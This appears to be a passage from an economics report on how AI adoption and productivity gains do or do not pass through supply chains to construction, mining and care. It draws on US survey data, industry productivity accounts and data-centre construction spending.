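Most of these tests cover a quarter, a year or five years, and don't trace how an effect builds up or fades. Ho and colleagues, whose theory splits an industry's effect on GDP into an immediate and a later part, checked it against US data with a method called *local projections*. One estimates a separate regression for each number of years ahead, *h*:

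GDP growth in year *t* + *h* = constant + *bₕ* × one sector's TFP growth in year *t* + everything else

Plotting *b*₀, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on shows how the effect develops, without assuming anything about how industries trade with one another. The estimates largely matched the model, including its result that goods-producing sectors overtake services over three years. TFP growth in wholesale and retail trade went with a large rise in GDP that soon faded, while growth in food and accommodation was linked to GDP only in the same year. The effect of TFP growth in construction lasted, because builders supply much of what other industries invest in, including 80 percent of the investment goods that real estate buys.

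The estimates are unbiased only if TFP growth is unrelated to other causes of GDP growth. That is doubtful for construction. Firms keep some of their crews through a slump, so measured TFP falls when orders fall. A recovery in orders could then raise both measured TFP and later GDP.

The results concern construction as a supplier to everyone else. They don't show that builders gain when engineers improve.

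One observation behind the method, reported by Ho and colleagues, is that TFP growth in different industries hardly moves together in postwar US data. This is hard to reconcile with *Bottlenecks*, because if a customer's TFP rose by 0.8 points for each point of growth among its suppliers, we would expect some common movement. Both could be right, since *Bottlenecks* uses five-year periods and hundreds of narrow industries, and effects at that level may disappear in year-to-year data on broad sectors. But the apparent conflict is another reason to treat the coefficient on average supplier growth with caution. Cross-country regressions in *Bottlenecks* raise a similar doubt, because productivity growth among domestic suppliers predicts a customer's growth much better than growth among foreign suppliers does. Nearby suppliers may matter more, or neighbouring industries may share influences unrelated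 to what they buy from each other.

### From factories to building sites and care homes

Most of this evidence comes from manufacturing. The four-shock study covers only factories, as MIT News noted, so both the shocks and their measured effects are in manufacturing. The baseline in *Bottlenecks* leaves out law firms, software companies and engineering practices, even as suppliers. If an AI gain in professional services reached a nursing home, these samples would include neither the supplier nor the customer.

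The wider version in *Bottlenecks* includes industries outside manufacturing, but they are only 42 of 504 industries, or about 8 percent of the observations. Weighting industries by sales makes them count for much more, but β₂ then falls to −0.303, about the size of its standard error. So the estimate that gives most weight to sectors like construction and care is the weakest, unless it allows for separate industry trends. TFP is also less reliable outside manufacturing, especially in care.

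In the wider version, an improvement in one set of suppliers would normally leave customers better off, even if uneven progress is harmful. Suppose professional services make up a fifth of builders' intermediate purchases, and the TFP of those services rises by 20 percent over five years while other suppliers' TFP stays flat. Average supplier TFP then rises by 4 points, which adds 3.7 points to builders' TFP, since β₁ is 0.915 in this version. The variance of suppliers' TFP growth is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.0064, which takes away 0.6 points. Builders' TFP would end up about 3 percent higher, in addition to whatever they save on fees.

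The equation breaks down for very large gains. With the same shares, builders' TFP peaks when services TFP has risen by about 63 percent and then declines, so doubling services TFP would help builders less than raising it by half. In the underlying model, a supplier's progress never hurts. The decline comes from the approximation that produced the variance term, which is adequate only for modest differences, so the equation can't reliably predict what happens if AI makes some services nearly free.

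A gain of 3 percent is probably too high for builders in any case, because the equation treats a customer that buys little from others the same as one that buys a lot. Manufacturers spent 65 cents of each dollar of output on intermediate inputs in 2009, compared with about 49 cents for the group that includes construction and an estimated 37 cents for care. If spillovers shrink in proportion to purchases, the effect on builders would be about three quarters of the effect on factories, and the effect on care homes a little over half.

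The mechanism may also be weaker outside manufacturing. A car maker designs a new model every few years and can build in better batteries and sensors each time. A builder can do something similar with better plans, if the crews change how they work. A nursing home mostly uses accounting and payroll, and better accounting does little to change how an aide helps a resident out of bed. Medical equipment makers are more promising suppliers, but Acemoglu and colleagues list surgical and medical instruments among the industries that uneven progress holds back most.

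## Surveys of which industries use AI, and how use passes between firms

The main American source on which businesses use AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the latest results, for 19 October to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of businesses with employees said they had, and the rate in health care and social assistance was 25.3 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running tabulation by the consultant Kent Applied.

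Businesses in office industries are much more likely to use AI than those in physical ones. *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (Poets&Quants for Undergrads, 2026) reports an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork in which 43.7 percent of information businesses used AI in July. LendingTree's ranking of sectors gives rates of 12.3 percent for construction and 6.8 percent for mining, which match the Census Bureau survey that closed on 3 May. The table adds the Bureau's own rates for that survey, from *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and winter rates from the North Carolina Department of Commerce and the Minneapolis Fed.

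| Percent of US businesses that used AI | Winter 2025–26 | Early May 2026 | July 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 38 | 39.7 | 43.7 | – |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 34 | – | 37.6 | – |
| Finance and insurance | 30 | 33.9 | 36.0 | – |
| Health care and social assistance | about 20 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| Construction | 9 | 12.3 | – | – |
| Mining, including oil and gas | – | 6.8 | – | – |
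| All businesses with employees | 18 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 25.0 |

*A dash means that the analyses named above give no figure for that date.*

The health care row overstates AI use in care, because it includes doctors' offices and hospitals. Kent Applied finds that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient practices. The rate in nursing homes is therefore probably closer to the rate in construction than to the rate in doctors' offices.

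### Who answers

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, which the Bureau redraws every year and splits into six panels. Each panel gets the questions once every 12 weeks, so about 200,000 businesses receive them every two weeks. Answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 117,000 replies, a response rate of around 10 percent, over the winter when the Bureau added a longer set of questions on AI.

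The Bureau reweights the answers by state and business size, and separately by sector and size. This corrects for a nationwide shortage of small builders among respondents, for example, but not for a shortage only in Ohio. It also can't correct for differences between small builders who fill in online questionnaires and those who don't. If those who respond are keener on software, the published rate of AI use is too high.

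A business with workplaces in more than one sector counts in the national total but not in any sector's rate. A nursing-home chain with a separate headquarters should therefore be missing from the health care rate, and an oil company that also runs refineries should be missing from the mining rate. These are the businesses most likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Mining's 6.8 percent rate may therefore describe quarries and small drilling contractors better than the companies that produce most of the oil.

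Sector rates are also imprecise. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, puts their standard errors at 1 to 3 percentage points. If construction's standard error is 2 points, the 90 percent confidence interval around its 12.3 percent rate runs from about 9 to 16 percent.

### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used a chatbot to write advertisements could fairly answer no. On 17 November the Bureau started asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the national rate was 17.3 percent, up from 10 percent in September. The jump includes a little real growth, because a government shutdown had interrupted the survey between the two readings, but most of it must come from the new question.

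The jump varied by industry. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a rise of 10.6 percentage points, or 47 percent, in professional services and 7.5 points, or 159 percent, in manufacturing. Those figures imply that reported AI use went from 22.6 to 33.2 percent in professional services and from 4.7 to 12.2 percent in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as factories to report using AI under the old question but less than three times as likely under the new one, largely because the survey had begun to count office work in factories.

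The survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, its questions now use the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, and include new examples such as forecasting and product design. The national rate barely changed, from 24.6 percent before the new wording to 24.2 percent after it. The rate in health care and social assistance fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, but it has changed by about 3 points between surveys several times this year, so the new wording may not have caused the drop.

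### Counting firms and counting workers

All these rates are *firm-weighted*, so a two-person builder counts as much as a contractor with a thousand workers. An *employment-weighted* rate counts each business in proportion to its workforce. Suppose nine builders employ 10 people each and a tenth employs 110. If only the tenth uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 10 percent and the employment-weighted rate is 55 percent. For the United States over the winter, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a firm-weighted rate of 18 percent and an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent.

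The employment-weighted rate is more useful for studying supply chains, because large firms make most sales. It still doesn't show how many people use AI, because it counts a company's whole workforce even if only one department uses AI.

Other surveys find much more use. Allen compares the Census figure of 18 percent with an employment-weighted rate of 78 percent from a November 2025 survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and with a household survey in which 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI at work. Allen thinks the results differ mainly because of who gets asked, since companies with 250 or more workers are 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56.2 percent of workers. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate only to 32 percent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Allen also suggests that people answering the Census survey may have more substantial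 use in mind, and that executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI.

In the second quarter of 2026, 43.5 percent of construction workers said they used generative AI for work, more than three times the share of construction firms that reported using AI. The workers' figure comes from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), which draws on the same household survey. It was 51.4 percent one quarter earlier, a swing that suggests the survey reaches few construction workers. Still, the household survey would count an estimator at a large contractor who asks a chatbot to tidy up a bid, while the survey of firms may miss that use.

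In September 2026, 55.9 percent of businesses paid for an AI product or service, according to Ramp data reported in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The figure covers businesses in the payments company's transaction data and counts any that paid for AI during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Ramp's customers may not resemble American business as a whole, and probably include few family-run care homes.

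### What users do with it, and why others don't

The winter questions covered 15 business functions, and 57 percent of the businesses using AI applied it in three or fewer. Of these users, 52 percent applied it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Writing and editing were by far the most common tasks that employees gave to generative AI.

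Which function a supplier automates matters a great deal to its customers. An engineering practice that uses AI to write its newsletters has no reason to charge less for plans, so Goldschlag's high-use sectors may be passing on less to customers than their rates of AI use suggest. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) give some support to this in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

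Nationally, 10.1 percent of AI-using businesses had replaced an employee's task with AI and 16.1 percent had replaced software or equipment, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. So AI may also change how much businesses buy from the information sector. For example, a builder who replaces an estimating subscription with a general chatbot has adopted AI and cut an intermediate input.

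In WeWork's analysis, 61.6 percent of businesses that don't use AI say it isn't applicable to them. In the North Carolina report, not knowing what AI can do is the second most common reason for not using it, ahead of cost. The two answers are hard to separate, because an owner who doesn't know what AI can do can't judge whether it applies. A bricklaying firm may still be right that AI has little to offer it today.

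Canada's official survey shows a similar pattern. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2 percent of businesses had used AI in the year before the spring of 2026, and 40.0 percent said it was not relevant to them. The rate was 42.3 percent in information and cultural industries, 40.4 percent in finance and insurance, 32.4 percent in professional services and 9.2 percent in construction. The response rate was higher than in the United States, with 9,251 replies from a sample of 21,105. Like the old American question, Canada's asks about using AI to produce goods or deliver services, but it covers 12 months instead of two weeks. The close match with American rates is partly coincidence, and the ranking of industries is more reliable than the levels. In Australia the same three industries led in 2024–25, with information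 at 38 percent and the other two at 24 percent each, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Physical industries have been catching up in relative terms, but the gap in percentage points has not clearly shrunk. In early 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Census figures showing AI use at 1.4 percent in construction and 18.1 percent in information, a ratio of 13 to one. By May 2026 the ratio had fallen to about three to one, while the gap had grown from 16.7 to 27.4 points. The change in the survey question affects both comparisons and probably exaggerates the fall in the ratio, as it did for factories.

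Under the survey question introduced in November 2025, the gap in AI use between information and construction firms went from about 29 points in the winter to 27.4 in May. The standard errors are too large to distinguish this from no change. In May, 15.0 percent of construction firms expected to be using AI within six months, up from 12.3, while mining firms expected no increase. Late in 2025, Goldschlag found that manufacturers and wholesalers expected increases of 5 to 6 points and that finance and professional services expected about 3. If these expectations are right, the gap will start to close because slower industries are adopting AI themselves, rather than gaining from it through their suppliers.

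### AI inside purchased products

A builder can depend on AI and still truthfully tell the Census Bureau that the firm doesn't use it. If an engineering firm uses AI to draft the builder's plans, the builder has only bought plans, so it answers no. It also answers no if the maker of its scheduling software uses AI to write the code, since the software itself is ordinary, though it may be cheaper or better as a result.

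A scheduling program with a new feature for predicting late deliveries is a harder case. If a model produces the predictions, the builder is using AI in a business function and strictly should answer yes. But the feature may have arrived in a routine update, with no mention of AI on the screen, so an honest owner could answer no or tick "don't know", as about a tenth of respondents do. The two-week window adds more false negatives, because a firm that used AI for a bid last month and hasn't bid since should also answer no.

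The core question doesn't ask separately about AI in purchased products, and the 12.3 percent includes firms that only use AI to write emails. So neither a low nor a high rate in construction shows how much builders gain from AI.

### Customers, suppliers and people who change jobs

A business may also adopt AI because a trading partner has. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) tested this in *Publishing to Coordinate*, using scientific papers on AI that employees of large American companies published between 2014 and 2019. They reason, much as in the standard model of general-purpose technologies, that a supplier hesitates to hire AI specialists for one customer's needs because the money is wasted if that customer changes its plans. When the customer's employees publish AI research, the supplier has a public sign that the customer is serious about AI.

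Researchers measured AI adoption by the number of a supplier's employees with AI skills. When a company's AI publications rose by one standard deviation (a typical variation in the data), its suppliers had 7.1 percent more such employees the following year. The link was stronger in newer relationships and more complicated supply chains. Patents had no such effect, and the researchers take this as evidence that openness matters.

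The timing and the comparisons within each company rule out some other explanations, but the authors accept that others remain possible. For example, a company planning a large AI project might publish papers and also ask its suppliers to prepare. The customer would still have prompted the suppliers, but the papers would be a by-product of the project.

For builders and nursing homes to take up AI through their supply chains, adoption would have to pass from suppliers, such as software and engineering firms, to customers. Jiao and colleagues found no significant link between a company's AI publications and adoption by its customers, partners or competitors. A mine that takes up AI could prompt its engineering firms to follow, but the study found no evidence of the reverse. The data end before ChatGPT and measure specialist staff, so they are weak evidence of whether a small firm will try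 a chatbot its accountant recommends.

People who change employers carry knowledge with them. *AI Spillover is Different* tracks the movement of AI workers between more than 16,000 American companies, using over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from others that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology. The gains were large when the workers came from companies that had few layers of management and experimented constantly, and small otherwise. The proposed explanation is that such companies train generalists, who can adapt what they know to a new employer.

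This route depends on hiring rather than purchases, and mining, construction and care are poorly placed to use it because so many of their businesses are small. Among Canadian businesses that used AI, 8.2 percent of those with one to four employees had hired someone with AI skills, compared with 32.8 percent of those with 100 or more. The shares that had used outside consultants or vendors were 10.7 and 30.2 percent.

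## Industry statistics since 2022: productivity, prices and data-centre demand

If AI has made engineering, software or accounting cheaper to supply, the first sign should be slower price growth in the industries that sell them. Highfill and Samuels looked for this in the joint BEA and BLS industry accounts in two 2026 papers, one on productivity (February) and one on costs and prices (April).

### Prices and costs at the suppliers

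The accounts split the private economy into 61 industries, but the Census surveys of AI use had usable figures for only 19 broad sectors, so every industry in a sector got the same ranking. Highfill and Samuels called a sector AI-intensive if it was in the top quarter for reported use in 2022. The group has 11 industries: four in information, three in professional services, two in real estate and rental, plus head offices and education. Mining and construction were in the bottom quarter. A sector could qualify as AI-intensive with only 7.1 percent of its businesses using AI, and businesses that had only tested AI counted as users.

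They compared 2022 and 2023 with the years back to 1998, in both groups of industries.

| Average per year | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, to 2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output prices, percent | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | −2.3 |
| TFP growth, percent | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +2.1 |
| Change in labour's share of costs, points | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

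*Every industry counts equally, whatever its size.*

The last column gives the estimates. AI-intensive industries raised their prices 2.3 points a year more slowly than expected from their own past and the experience of other industries. The standard error is 0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Labour's share of costs fell by 1.1 points a year relative to other industries, while the shares of capital and materials rose.

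The other columns make AI look like a less likely explanation. Prices in AI-intensive industries rose faster after 2021 than before, but prices elsewhere sped up much more, which opened the gap. Likewise, only 1.3 of the 2.1 points of extra relative TFP growth came from AI-intensive industries speeding up, and 0.9 came from the rest slowing down.

The price and TFP results are also nearly the same result. Highfill and Samuels use the price equation to split the 2.3 points. Labour costs subtracted 1.1 points and returns to capital added about 1.0, though the capital estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. With the smaller items included, input prices account for only about 0.2 of the 2.3 points, and faster TFP growth accounts for the rest. A single measurement error could therefore produce both findings. If the software price index rises too slowly, measured software output and TFP both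 grow too fast.

### Why this is not yet an effect of AI

The comparison assumes that without AI the two groups of industries would have changed by the same amount, which is a weak assumption around 2022. Before 2022, workers without a bachelor's degree received 9 cents of each dollar of output in the AI-intensive industries and 19 cents in the others. After 2021, the cost of these workers added much more to price growth than before in the other industries, but hardly any more in the AI-intensive ones. This difference accounts for 0.7 of the 1.1 points on labour costs. A general rise in pay for restaurant, warehouse and care workers after the pandemic would produce the same difference even without AI.

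The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with how few businesses were using AI. If those businesses made a fifth of their industry's sales, their own TFP growth would have to rise by more than 10 points a year to raise the whole industry's by 2.1 points. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so one of the two years was almost over before most people had heard of generative AI.

Highfill and Samuels repeated the test with sectors ranked by AI use in 2018, which replaced education (one industry) with finance (four industries). The price result held, at −2.4 points, but the TFP result was no longer distinguishable from zero. They make no causal claim and call the work exploratory.

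Two later BEA papers leave the question open. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared the same industries across states, using a Gallup survey of workers. Real output grew faster after 2020 where more workers reported frequent AI use. The pattern disappeared when they used the Census survey of businesses, which ranks industries but not states. The workers were surveyed in 2025 and 2026, but the output figures end in 2024, so growing businesses may have taken up AI rather than grown because of it. According to TechInformed's summary, the other paper, from July 2026, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

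### What the comparison can't see downstream

Even if AI did lower suppliers' prices, the effect would be hard to trace to construction with these accounts, because BEA assumes that every industry pays the same price for a given input. Nobody has observed what engineers charged builders, so when the measured price of engineering falls, the accounts assume it falls equally for builders. Any drop in construction's input costs calculated this way is only the supplier's price change multiplied by an entry in the use table.

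The comparison between groups subtracts any supply-chain effect on mining, construction and care, because all three are in the group of other industries. If AI lowered their costs through what they buy, their prices would rise more slowly too, and the gap between the groups would shrink.

The multiplication still gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the 2.3-point figure is right for both years, and builders spent an estimated 10 cents per dollar on professional and business services, their costs would be about 0.5 percent lower, or $1,800 on the $400,000 house. Builders probably would not have noticed the saving, because prices in the other industries were rising by 5.6 percent a year at the time.

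### The opposite result from producer prices

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, finds that after the last quarter of 2022, annual producer price inflation rose by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points in the industries most exposed to AI (the top fifth) relative to the least exposed fifth. The study covers several hundred narrow industries. It estimates exposure, meaning how much of an industry's work AI could do, from the importance of four activities in the industry's jobs: thinking creatively, getting information, processing it and analysing data. The result stays positive when the cut-offs change, and it roughly doubles when the mix of jobs comes from 2007 instead of 2019.

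Abo-Zaid's explanation is that firms pay for software, retraining and reorganisation first and pass those costs on to customers. That is possible, but the two studies differ in ways that could give their results opposite signs even if AI's effects were the same.

One difference between the studies is how they rank industries. Highfill and Samuels rank sectors by reported AI use, whereas an exposure measure ranks an industry full of analysts highly whether or not its firms use AI. Abo-Zaid cites a 2025 study of European industries by Borowski and colleagues in which higher adoption went with lower producer-price inflation. The two adoption studies therefore agree with each other, and the exposure study disagrees with both.

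The date at which "after" begins may matter more. Suppose steel and software prices both rise by 2 percent in a normal year, and neither industry uses any AI. Steel prices rise by 10 percent in 2022 and 2 percent in 2023, while software prices rise by 3 percent in both years. If 2022 counts as "after", as it does in Highfill and Samuels, steel inflation rises by 4 points and software inflation by 1, so AI would seem to have held software prices down. If 2023 is instead compared with 2022, steel inflation falls by 8 points and software inflation doesn't change, so AI would seem to have pushed software prices up. Abo-Zaid's "after" begins at the very end of 2022. The largest of the three estimates, 1.1 points, measures the change from the six quarters just before that, when inflation was at its worst. The other two use all the data since 2007 and allow each industry its own trend, which should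 reduce the problem but not remove it.

Abo-Zaid also controls for the prices that industries pay their suppliers. That makes sense for studying AI's effects within an industry, but it removes any savings that came through purchases. So neither study can show whether builders or nursing homes paid less because their suppliers used AI. I'd put a little more weight on Highfill and Samuels because they rank industries by AI use, but not enough to be confident about the sign of the effect.

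### TFP by sector

The accounts for 2024 add a third year. BEA compares the years since 2021 with the 24 before.

| Contribution to US TFP growth, percentage points a year | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Other services, including professional services and health care | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Finance, insurance, real estate and rental | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Agriculture and mining | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Information | 0.12 | 0.11 |
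| Trade | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Manufacturing | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Construction | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Whole economy | 0.66 | 0.60 |

*The table leaves out government and the sector that combines transport, warehousing and utilities.*

TFP growth in the whole economy was slightly slower after 2021 than before. Services contributed much more than before, and nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole. Manufacturing went from the largest contributor to a small drag, and construction's drag doubled. Information, the sector with the most AI use, contributed no more than before.

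The "other services" category combines care with law firms, restaurants and schools, so it has no figure for care alone. The separate BLS figures help a little, although they cover a different period and define output differently.

| Percent a year | TFP, 2019–24 | TFP, 2024 only | Output, 2019–24 | All inputs, 2019–24 | Purchased services, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical services | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
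| Information | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 2.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Construction | −0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Utilities | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −5.8 |

These figures come from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). BLS has since updated them with new employment data (*Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026), so small differences between industries mean little.

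BLS attributes most of the pickup in TFP growth since 2019 to professional and technical services, which suggests that they, rather than care, explain much of the rise in "other services". But TFP in both professional and technical services and information grew more slowly in 2024 than over the five years as a whole. If AI were the cause, one would expect faster growth in 2024, because far more businesses were using it then than in 2020.

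Mining's TFP grew quickly because its inputs shrank faster than its output. Oil and gas probably account for most of that growth. In BLS's *Labor Productivity for Mining*, output per hour in mines and quarries other than oil and gas fell 12 percent between 2021 and 2024. For mining as a whole, BLS reports that output per hour fell 6.5 percent in 2022, then rose 1.9 percent in 2023 and 5.4 percent in 2024, so it was about the same in 2024 as in 2021.

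### The services that builders bought

In the BLS table, construction's use of purchased services grew by about 64 percent over five years, while its output rose by 8 percent. On its face, this is what we would expect if AI automation spreads through supply chains, because builders are buying much more from industries that are becoming more productive.

The price of services can't have fallen enough to explain why builders used 52 percent more services per unit of output. With an elasticity of substitution of one, the relative price would have had to fall by about a third, and with a lower elasticity it would have had to fall further. Highfill and Samuels's estimate comes to a fall of less than 5 percent over two years. Builders may instead have outsourced work they used to do themselves, or taken on projects that need more design, such as data centres.

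Builders' intermediate inputs grew by 3.4 percent a year, with materials growing by 1.9 percent and services by 10.4 percent. These rates are consistent only if services make up about a fifth of intermediate inputs, or roughly 10 cents per dollar of output. The 22 cents used earlier, which comes from the group that includes farms and mines, is therefore probably about double the true figure for construction. A 20 percent cut in the price of all services would probably save builders at most about 2 percent directly, rather than 4.

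A measurement error could also explain part of construction's poor record. If the price indexes for services rise too slowly, the statistics overstate growth in builders' use of services and understate their TFP growth. If services had grown only as fast as construction's output, inputs would have grown by about 0.9 points a year less, and construction's TFP would have risen by about 0.2 percent a year instead of falling by 0.7. The same error would overstate productivity growth at the professional firms that sell the services. Fast growth at suppliers and slow growth at their customers is also the pattern one would expect if AI gains weren't spreading.

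### A few industries account for most of the gains

Output per hour has done better than TFP since 2022. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, examined how widely industries shared in the improvement. They ranked detailed industries from the lowest contributor to the highest and added up the contributions in that order. If all industries had gained equally, the running total would climb steadily. For mid-2022 to mid-2025, it stayed below zero until it covered industries producing about 64 percent of the economy's value added, then climbed steeply to 2.5 points a year. In 2010–19 the total was only 1.2 points, but industries shared it more evenly.

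The top four contributors were retail trade, information, professional services, and real estate and rental. They had also led in the 2010s, and their contributions nearly doubled. Mining's contribution went from small or negative to clearly positive.

Industries where the share of businesses using AI was 10 percentage points higher had about 2 points more growth in output per hour. The link is moderate, with AI use accounting for 19 percent of the differences in growth, and causation could run in either direction. AI use explains less than 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry's contribution rose compared with the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, rose more than the information industry's, although manufacturing used AI less.

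Çakır Melek and Miller take the narrowness as a sign that adoption is still spreading. It could also mean that AI contributed little to the pickup. Syverson points out in the Economic Innovation Group essay that output per hour began growing faster in mid-2022, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. Meanwhile, TFP growth in private nonfarm business was 0.8 percent in 2025, after slowing for two years in a row (BLS, *Total Factor Productivity*, 2026). In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted sectors by AI exposure and found no clear change in the gap between the most and least exposed.

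Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, are more positive. They separate businesses that create new products and methods from those that use them, and conclude that AI raises TFP among the creators and the use of intangible capital, such as software, among the users. If so, AI is already affecting official productivity figures, and its effect on a builder would be recorded as better software, with no change in the builder's TFP. BEA's figures loosely fit this view. Software capital added 0.29 points a year to US growth in 2021–24, up from 0.19 before. But the software industry grew for years without AI, and this total doesn't show how much of the extra software went to builders or nursing homes.

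### Orders for data centres

AI firms also buy from other industries, starting with construction. By October 2026, US spending on data-centre construction had reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, compared with $1.6 billion in January 2014 (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). It passed spending on office construction in April 2025. The October rate was 94 percent higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion*), which works out to an increase of about $51 billion.

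If data-centre builders buy 49 cents of intermediate inputs per dollar, as the wider group used earlier does, the extra $51 billion brings their suppliers about $25 billion of orders. About $5 billion of that would go to services, including the engineers who may be using AI to draw the plans. These figures exclude the servers, which cost more than the building. Many servers are imported, and Soto and colleagues find that imports cancelled much of the boost to US GDP in quarters when imports jumped.

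Total construction spending in September 2026 was at an annual rate of $2,186 billion, 2.7 percent less than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau. Data centres still account for only about 5 percent of that spending. Private construction other than data centres fell by about $88 billion in the year to August, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026).

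Construction spending figures can't show whether data centres are taking electricians and switchgear from other projects, although the timing is consistent with this. In Obando (2026), *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*, Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, describes other projects as "being held back". High interest rates or weak demand for factories and offices would produce the same spending pattern. A better test would be whether electricians' pay and the price of electrical equipment have risen fastest where data centres are being built.

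### More output or more productivity

Data-centre demand has clearly raised sales in one part of construction, but it is much less clear that it has made builders more productive. The industry TFP figures end in 2024, before data centres overtook offices, so they exclude most of the boom. Construction's TFP rose by 1.2 percent in 2024 after a poor run, but one year's rise could simply reflect builders having more work for crews they already employed.

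Spending figures are also in dollars, so if contractors charge more because electricians are scarce, spending rises without any more building. Statisticians will then record more output unless their price index captures the increase, and data centres are an unusual product to price.

Similar doubts apply to productivity across the economy. Investment orders raise GDP, and if employment barely grows, output per worker rises too. In February 2026 The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding output driven by such investment. It also cited Harvard economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment produced about 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025.

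Data centres keep buying electricity long after construction ends. Utilities' output grew by 1.8 percent in 2024, compared with 0.3 percent a year since 2019. Their inputs grew by 3.4 percent, so their TFP fell by 1.6 percent. Growing demand could plausibly explain the fall, since utilities have to pay for plants and lines before they can sell the power. But air conditioning, electric cars and storm repairs affect the same figures, so the fall isn't proof of an effect from data centres.

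Metal mining is the furthest up the supply chain from data centres and the hardest to assess. Data centres need copper for wiring, but the orders can go to a mine in Chile as easily as one in Arizona. Where American mines do get the orders, their productivity could well fall, because high metal prices make it worthwhile to dig poorer ore, which takes more hours and more crushing per tonne of metal. The 12 percent fall in output per hour since 2021 would fit this explanation, but that figure also covers coal mines and gravel pits, and the fall began before the data-centre boom.

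Data-centre construction may affect customers with no direct connection to it mainly through prices. Abo-Zaid estimates that it was associated with US inflation being 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year higher between 2014 and 2025, but this is only a correlation. For AI-related capital, one version of the same approach gives an estimate of 3.5 points a year since 2007, which is more than total inflation over that period.

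The average industry outside the AI-intensive group spends about 3 cents of each dollar of output on energy, so its costs would rise by about 0.3 percent if data centres pushed up its energy prices by 10 percent. For a builder, that would offset about two thirds of the 0.5 percent that cheaper professional services might have saved.

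## Evidence from mining, construction and care

Studies of individual workplaces can show some of what happened inside a pit, a building site or a nursing home, which industry totals can't. Since 2024, these studies have covered driverless trucks, software that checks permit applications, and dictation for nurses. Many come from companies that sell the tools, and few have a comparison group, so it is usually clearer that a tool helped than how much it helped.

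### Mining

Capital's share of US mining revenue is about three times labour's, so a mine gains more from keeping expensive machines busy than from cutting hours of office work. Driverless trucks that haul rock can run for more of the day because they don't stop for shift changes or meals. Skillings, a mining trade site, cites company estimates of about 700 extra operating hours a year per truck, which is 8 percent of the hours in a year, and haulage costs about 15 percent lower.

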